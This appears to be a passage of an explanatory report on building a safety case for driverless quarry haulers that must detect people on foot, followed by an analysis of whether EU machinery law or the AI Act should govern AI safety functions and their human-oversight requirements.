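The machine sub-claim covers only vehicles. The quarry would like to extend it to people on foot, but its evidence that a hauler reliably detects them is too weak. Even with gates and separate roads, the quarry needs 1,500 faultless trials to show that the haulers would miss no more than one person in a hundred years.

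The quarry has run 300 trials, all in clear daylight. They support a miss rate below one in 100 at 95 per cent confidence. With five encounters expected a year, the rate of missed people could still be 0.05 a year, five times the target. The quarry has no evidence for thick dust or darkness, so this goal keeps the diamond that marks it as undeveloped in the GSN diagram.

The team could postpone the pilot and stage another 1,200 encounters. Or it could restrict the pilot so that the top claim no longer depends on the missing evidence, which is why there are limits on dust, darkness and walking. Before anyone leaves a vehicle, all haulers in that section stop, and that person attaches a personal padlock to a switch that prevents the haulers from restarting. The detector still runs, but the safety case does not rely on it.

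This restriction is disruptive because the quarry has a single ramp and every visit to it stops the whole fleet. The quarry also cannot use encounter counts to prove that the restriction works. At a miss rate of one in 100, encounters would have to fall to one a year to meet the target, and confirming that would take three years without an encounter. The safety argument therefore has to rest on how the lock works and on checks that people use it, while the team continues the detection trials that could later justify lifting the restriction.

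### Releasing the haulers in stages

The Department of Mines and Petroleum advises mines to start small and simple and to build up capacity gradually. The quarry could use four stages:

| Stage | Conditions for entry | Conditions for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Haulers run on an empty site | The map matches the ground, and the brakes and stop commands pass their tests | A hauler leaves its lane, ignores a stop or moves without a command |
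| 2. A safety driver rides in each hauler while other crews work | The team has closed every fault from stage 1, and the driver can brake and switch to manual | The driver has to prevent a collision |
| 3. One hauler runs driverless under supervision | Supervisors pass their tests, and a rescue drill succeeds | Somebody walks into a live section, or a supervisor approves an unsafe restart |
| 4. Two haulers run driverless, then four | Tests of route conflicts and simultaneous stops succeed with the larger number | Any stage 3 condition, or a supervisor who is busy more than 70 per cent of the time |

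The safety driver is both a safeguard and a person at risk. The 2015 code lists people aboard an operating autonomous vehicle among its hazards, and the 2018 Uber crash showed that a safety driver may not be watching. A driver who brakes early can also hide a fault, so engineers should replay each intervention to find out what the hauler would have done otherwise. Stage 2 provides little evidence about the supervisor's performance, because the supervisor knows that someone else can brake.

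The move from stage 3 to stage 4 should depend on tests passed and faults closed, and require at least a month without a dangerous failure. Such a month is weak evidence on its own. One hauler runs for about 200 hours in a month, and going that long without a dangerous failure rules out only rates above about one in 70 hours.

The 2015 code calls for formal approval by the system's builders, its operators, the regulator and other parties as needed. At the quarry, the supplier could sign for the haulers and their software, and the site manager could sign for the zone, the staffing and the remaining risk. An assessor with no stake in the launch date would sign to confirm that the safety argument is sound. The supervisors and the fitters' safety representative should see the case before anyone signs, because they are the most likely to know that a gate sticks or that people take a short cut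 to the crusher.

Everyone on site should be able to stop the haulers without permission. If the haulers are stopped under one of the conditions in the table, only the people who signed the safety case should be able to release them. The signatories have to agree on these conditions before the pilot, because a manager with a late delivery will find it easier to explain away an incident than to return the fleet to an earlier stage.

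### Changes that reopen the case

The safety case applies to the fleet that the team tested, but conditions in a quarry soon change. The 2015 code recommends approval before any change to the system's design or configuration, acceptance tests afterwards and a log of what changed. It also recommends that each test result be traceable to a version of the system. With those records, the team can follow the arrows in the GSN diagram from a changed part to the claims that depend on it.

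| Change | Sub-claims to reopen | Work before the haulers run again |
|---|---|---|
| New detection software | Machine, interface | Repeat the staged encounters and blinded-sensor tests |
| New route or crusher position | Machine, zone, communications | Survey the ground, measure radio coverage and return to stage 1 on that road |
| New fleet management software | Zone, supervisor, communications | Repeat the tests of route conflicts, lost links and restarts |
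| A fifth hauler or longer shifts | Supervisor, interface | Repeat the supervisors' tests at the new workload |

The quarry can define a range of routine changes in advance. Otherwise, every move of the rock face would reopen the whole safety case, and the haulers would hardly ever run. For example, the case could cover any loading point within 50 metres of the original, provided that the gradient stays below 10 per cent and the surveyor has measured the radio signal. A move within those limits would need only a checklist, while any other move would need new signatures.

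Changes in staff are harder to notice. The 2015 code lists the loss of competent people and their knowledge as a separate risk. If the two supervisors who caught all 29 staged hazards leave, their results no longer support the supervisor sub-claim.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In 2006 a fire broke out on a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The *Nimrod Review*, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger but did not. The people who prepared the case assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway. They left many hazards unresolved and treated the work largely as paperwork.

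Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful results in its favour. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe. For example, a quarry team with 300 successful trials and a launch date has little incentive to run the next trial in thick dust.

Supporters of safety cases answer that outsiders can at least challenge an explicit argument. An independent reviewer can ask for the trials in dust or add an eighth hazard to the list. But the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser for approving work it had not properly checked. The quarry's reviewer should therefore have the time to repeat some tests and the power to delay the launch, and should not depend on the supplier for the next contract.

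The safety case can also record doubts that may go unrecorded if they are only raised in a meeting. Version 3 of GSN added symbols for challenges, so a reviewer can attach "all trials took place in clear weather" to the detection claim. The challenge stays on the diagram until the team answers it with evidence or restricts the claim.

Another reply is to keep testing the safety case after launch. At Volvo's Electric Site, the SUCCESS Project Team attached measurable limits to parts of the safety argument and worked on comparing them with operating data, so that a breach would prompt an update. The quarry could set and monitor similar limits for radio delay, needless stops, gate entries and supervisors' response times. If the case assumes that a stop command arrives within half a second but the log shows two seconds on part of the ramp, the haulers should stop using that part until somebody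 has fixed the link or revised the argument.

A hauler's log omits people its sensors failed to detect, so the quarry needs an independent record, such as a fixed camera on the ramp. It also needs reports from drivers and fitters, who will make them only if they expect someone to act on them.

Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short and easy to understand, and that the people who operate the equipment be closely involved in writing them. For the quarry's supervisor, the most useful part may be a single page with the operating limits, the conditions for stopping, and the reason no hauler may move while a fitter is on foot.

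## Whether AI in machine safety should fall under machinery law or AI law

The quarry's safety case depends on evidence from the manufacturer about the software that detects people. The European Union's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, were both due to govern that evidence. In 2026 lawmakers decided that machinery law would govern it and told the European Commission to write the detailed AI requirements by August 2028.

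The Machinery Regulation requires a driverless machine to protect people by itself, while the AI Act makes human oversight a separate duty.

### What the AI Act would have required

AI in a machine is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and if the law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. A neural network that detects people and triggers a hauler's brakes clearly meets the first condition, but experts disagree about whether it meets the second.

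The maker of a high-risk system would have had to manage its risks, train and test it on suitable data, document it, and make it log events automatically. The system would also have needed appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 14 adds human oversight. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

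- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The manufacturer can build these measures into the product, specify measures for the user's company to take, or do both. Article 26 requires that company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

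### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, but hardly at all to those covered by Section B. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change as an amendment that negotiators received at short notice and that remained contentious for a long time.

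The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves only a few parts of the Act in force for high-risk AI in machinery, including the rule that classifies it as high-risk and a new article on real-world testing. Under that article, a member state could let a manufacturer test a new detector at the quarry, following a plan agreed with a national authority. The duties on data, records, accuracy and human oversight, and the employer's duties in Article 26, no longer apply directly.

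The Commission must replace the AI Act's design duties through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block but not rewrite. The delegated act will add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's design duties, including Article 14, and four further articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

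Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their systems meet the corresponding machinery requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard. It covers quality management and does not specify, for example, what proportion of kneeling fitters a detector should recognise. The machinery standards may also be late, because the European Commission (2025) asked for them to build on the AI Act's standards.

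No draft of the delegated act appears to have been public by early December 2026. On 5 November, the expert group approved four chapters of the official guide to the Machinery Regulation, covering subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The chapter on AI safety functions was not among them, and IBF Solutions reports that the drafting group had not yet agreed on it.

### Which machines need an outside assessment

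Most manufacturers assess their own machines and declare them compliant. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation (a different list from the AI Act's Annex I) lists the exceptions. Products in Part A must always involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised to assess products. According to the European Commission, manufacturers of Part B products can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

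Part A has six categories, and two of them concern AI. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes both. One covers separately sold safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The other covers machines with such systems built in, but only those systems need the assessment. Being driverless does not put a hauler on either list, so the route depends on how it detects people:

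| Detection system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, built in by the hauler's manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Fixed rules, sold separately as a device for detecting people | The manufacturer if harmonised standards cover everything, otherwise a notified body |
| Machine learning that continues after sale | A notified body |
| Neural network trained before sale and then frozen | Disputed |

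The last row probably describes most detectors a quarry would buy. Intertek (2025) argues that a frozen network still counts as self-evolving because its behaviour evolved during training. Intertek sells testing services and would gain from this reading, but the reading also makes sense for safety. A frozen network can miss a person in dust just as one that keeps learning can, and nobody wrote the rule it follows. However, "self-evolving" more naturally describes software that keeps changing.

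This dispute also affects which requirements apply. AI in machinery is high-risk only if the law requires a third party to assess the product, and the delegated act will cover only high-risk AI. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, a detector that the hauler's manufacturer builds in could be exempt from both notified-body assessment and the new requirements.

The lists can also change. European Union law puts a category with a serious inherent risk in Part A for reasons such as missing standards or uncertain risk assessment methods. Once good AI standards exist, the Commission could therefore move self-evolving components to Part B, where manufacturers can assess them without outside help. At the April 2026 meeting of the Commission's expert group, some participants asked for a review of which existing categories could be removed from the lists.

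### The case for machinery law

A detector's accuracy is a poor measure of safety unless the assessor also knows the machine's speed, brakes and surroundings. Detecting a person only when they are 25 metres from a hauler may be harmless at 15 km/h and fatal at 40 km/h. An assessor who examines the whole hauler can weigh these facts together, which is probably the best reason to keep AI requirements in machinery law.

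Industry has mostly argued from cost. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a technology trade association statement, welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimated that this would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. More than 50 industry associations had signed a joint letter calling for the change. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also supported it and described the existing rules as a straitjacket for industrial AI.

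The €600,000 is an upper figure, based on a study by an AI industry association and a venture capital firm's policy institute. "Double assessment" is also an exaggeration, because manufacturers of Section A products follow one procedure, in which the AI Act's requirements are added to those of the product law. This can still duplicate work, for instance if the two laws require different documents about the same test. But if the delegated act carries over all the AI Act's design duties, manufacturers will still face much of the cost of meeting them.

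Four associations, representing makers of construction, garden, materials-handling and machine-tool equipment, had earlier sought a larger concession. They asked to postpone third-party assessment of self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after the official guide had settled the subject, but dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason. Because the guide's AI chapter was still unfinished in November 2026, granting the request would have delayed the assessments from January 2027 to late 2028 at the earliest.

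### The case for keeping the AI Act

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents 45 million workers, had opposed that postponement partly because nobody knew when the guide would be ready. ETUC also argued that notified bodies can assess AI before harmonised standards exist, by working to the state of the art and practising on test models.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the 2026 change gave workers a promise in place of definite duties owed to them. They describe an invented case in which a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague of the driver. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one, so borrowing the AI Act's standards does not restore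 the lost duties.

They overstate the gap. The Machinery Regulation already limits what self-evolving machines may do and requires records of their safety-related decisions. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full. However, the regulation has nothing comparable to the AI Act's duties on training data.

The waiting period is also a weaker objection than it appears. The AI Act's duties for machinery were not due to apply until August 2027, and the 2026 law postponed the corresponding duties for other products to August 2028 too. As long as the Commission meets its deadline, the rules for machinery will therefore apply no later than those for products such as medical devices.

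The difference becomes serious if the Commission is late. The AI Act's duties will apply to medical devices in August 2028 even if the Commission does no more work, while machinery will have no equivalent duties until the delegated act applies. The AI standards have been delayed so often that the unions have good reason to worry that the act will be late too.

The consumer organisation BEUC shares their concern about delegated acts. Its director general, Agustin Reyna, told Bracy's publication that the reform "creates dangerous loopholes and confusion". Reyna was criticising the whole package, including possible exemptions for other products. The Commission has less freedom over machinery than this criticism suggests, because the law lists the duties it must reflect. But the delegated acts need not copy those duties exactly, and could make the requirements much vaguer.

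Ståhl and Romani also fear that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component until it excludes AI-supported braking. The 2026 law already excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience. But it includes any system whose failure would endanger people, so a fleet program that chooses the fastest routes would still count if an error could send two haulers towards each other.

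### Human oversight in the two laws

The comparison below sets Article 14 against the Machinery Regulation as it stands before the delegated act:

| Point | AI Act, Article 14 | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The person can detect abnormal behaviour | The supervisor gets a complete view of the machine, and alerts |
| Limits of the AI | The person can understand them | No specific rule for the supervisor |
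| Explanation | The person can interpret the output | A self-evolving machine communicates what it will do and why |
| Automation bias | The person can stay aware of it | No rule on bias, but designers must avoid tasks that need lengthy concentration |
| Override | The person can disregard or reverse the output | The supervisor can stop or start the machine or move it to safety |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | Remote stopping, which nothing may impede |
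| If the person does nothing | No rule in this article | The machine still performs its safety functions |
| Time to respond | No figure | No figure |

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) adds that people must still be able to intervene in machines with self-evolving behaviour. Machinery law therefore already covers monitoring, explanation and stopping. It does less to ensure that supervisors know the AI's limits. For example, a quarry supervisor who does not know that the camera software performs badly in dust may approve a dangerous restart.

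The AI Act protects workers less than the Machinery Regulation does when a supervisor makes a mistake. Suppose a hauler detects a fitter and stops, but the supervisor thinks the detector has picked up dust. Read literally, Article 14 of the AI Act would require a design that lets the supervisor override the detector. Under the Machinery Regulation, the hauler must keep protecting the fitter whatever the supervisor orders. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 leaves room to reconcile the two laws with a design that lets people stop the hauler at any time but never cancel a stop while the detector still registers a person.

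Neither sets a response time, which is a weakness. A supervisor could have every ability listed in Article 14 and still need 20 seconds to respond when only five are available. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since people in the drone experiments accepted over a quarter of the wrong advice even though they knew the aid made mistakes.

### What the delegated act would have to contain

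The manufacturers will have been right if the delegated act arrives on time, keeps the substance of every duty on the list, and lets them meet it through one risk assessment, one technical file and one notified body. The quarry's supplier could then use the same trials in dust to support both the detector's accuracy and the hauler's stopping distance. The unions will have been right if the act is late, covers only software that keeps learning after sale, or turns specific duties into general ones. Four details would show which has happened:

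1. **Data.** Manufacturers should have to show that training and test data represent the conditions of use, such as kneeling people and thick dust. A general duty to use "suitable" data would be much weaker.
2. **Records.** The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months, half the Machinery Regulation's year, so copying the AI Act here would lower protection. An investigator would also need the sensor data, because the log omits anyone the detector missed.
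3. **Oversight.** The act should add the missing duties on the AI's limits and automation bias without letting a supervisor cancel a protective stop.
4. **Incidents.** Manufacturers should have to report serious incidents, including those in which the person escaped unhurt if the act goes further than the AI Act. A study of machinery accidents for the Commission has struggled with inconsistent national data and limited detail.

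The summary of the new requirements by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists data, documentation and incident reporting but not human oversight. The summary is not exhaustive, and Article 14 of the law does cover human oversight, but oversight could easily receive less attention than duties that produce documents.

A delegated act that met all four conditions would still leave out Article 26, because that article is not on the Commission's list and Annex III governs how manufacturers design machines, not how employers staff them. Other EU laws require employers to train workers and consult them about new technology, but they do not specifically require that the person overseeing an AI system have the authority to overrule it. The quarry would therefore have to write into its safety case that the supervisor may close the ramp without asking the production manager.
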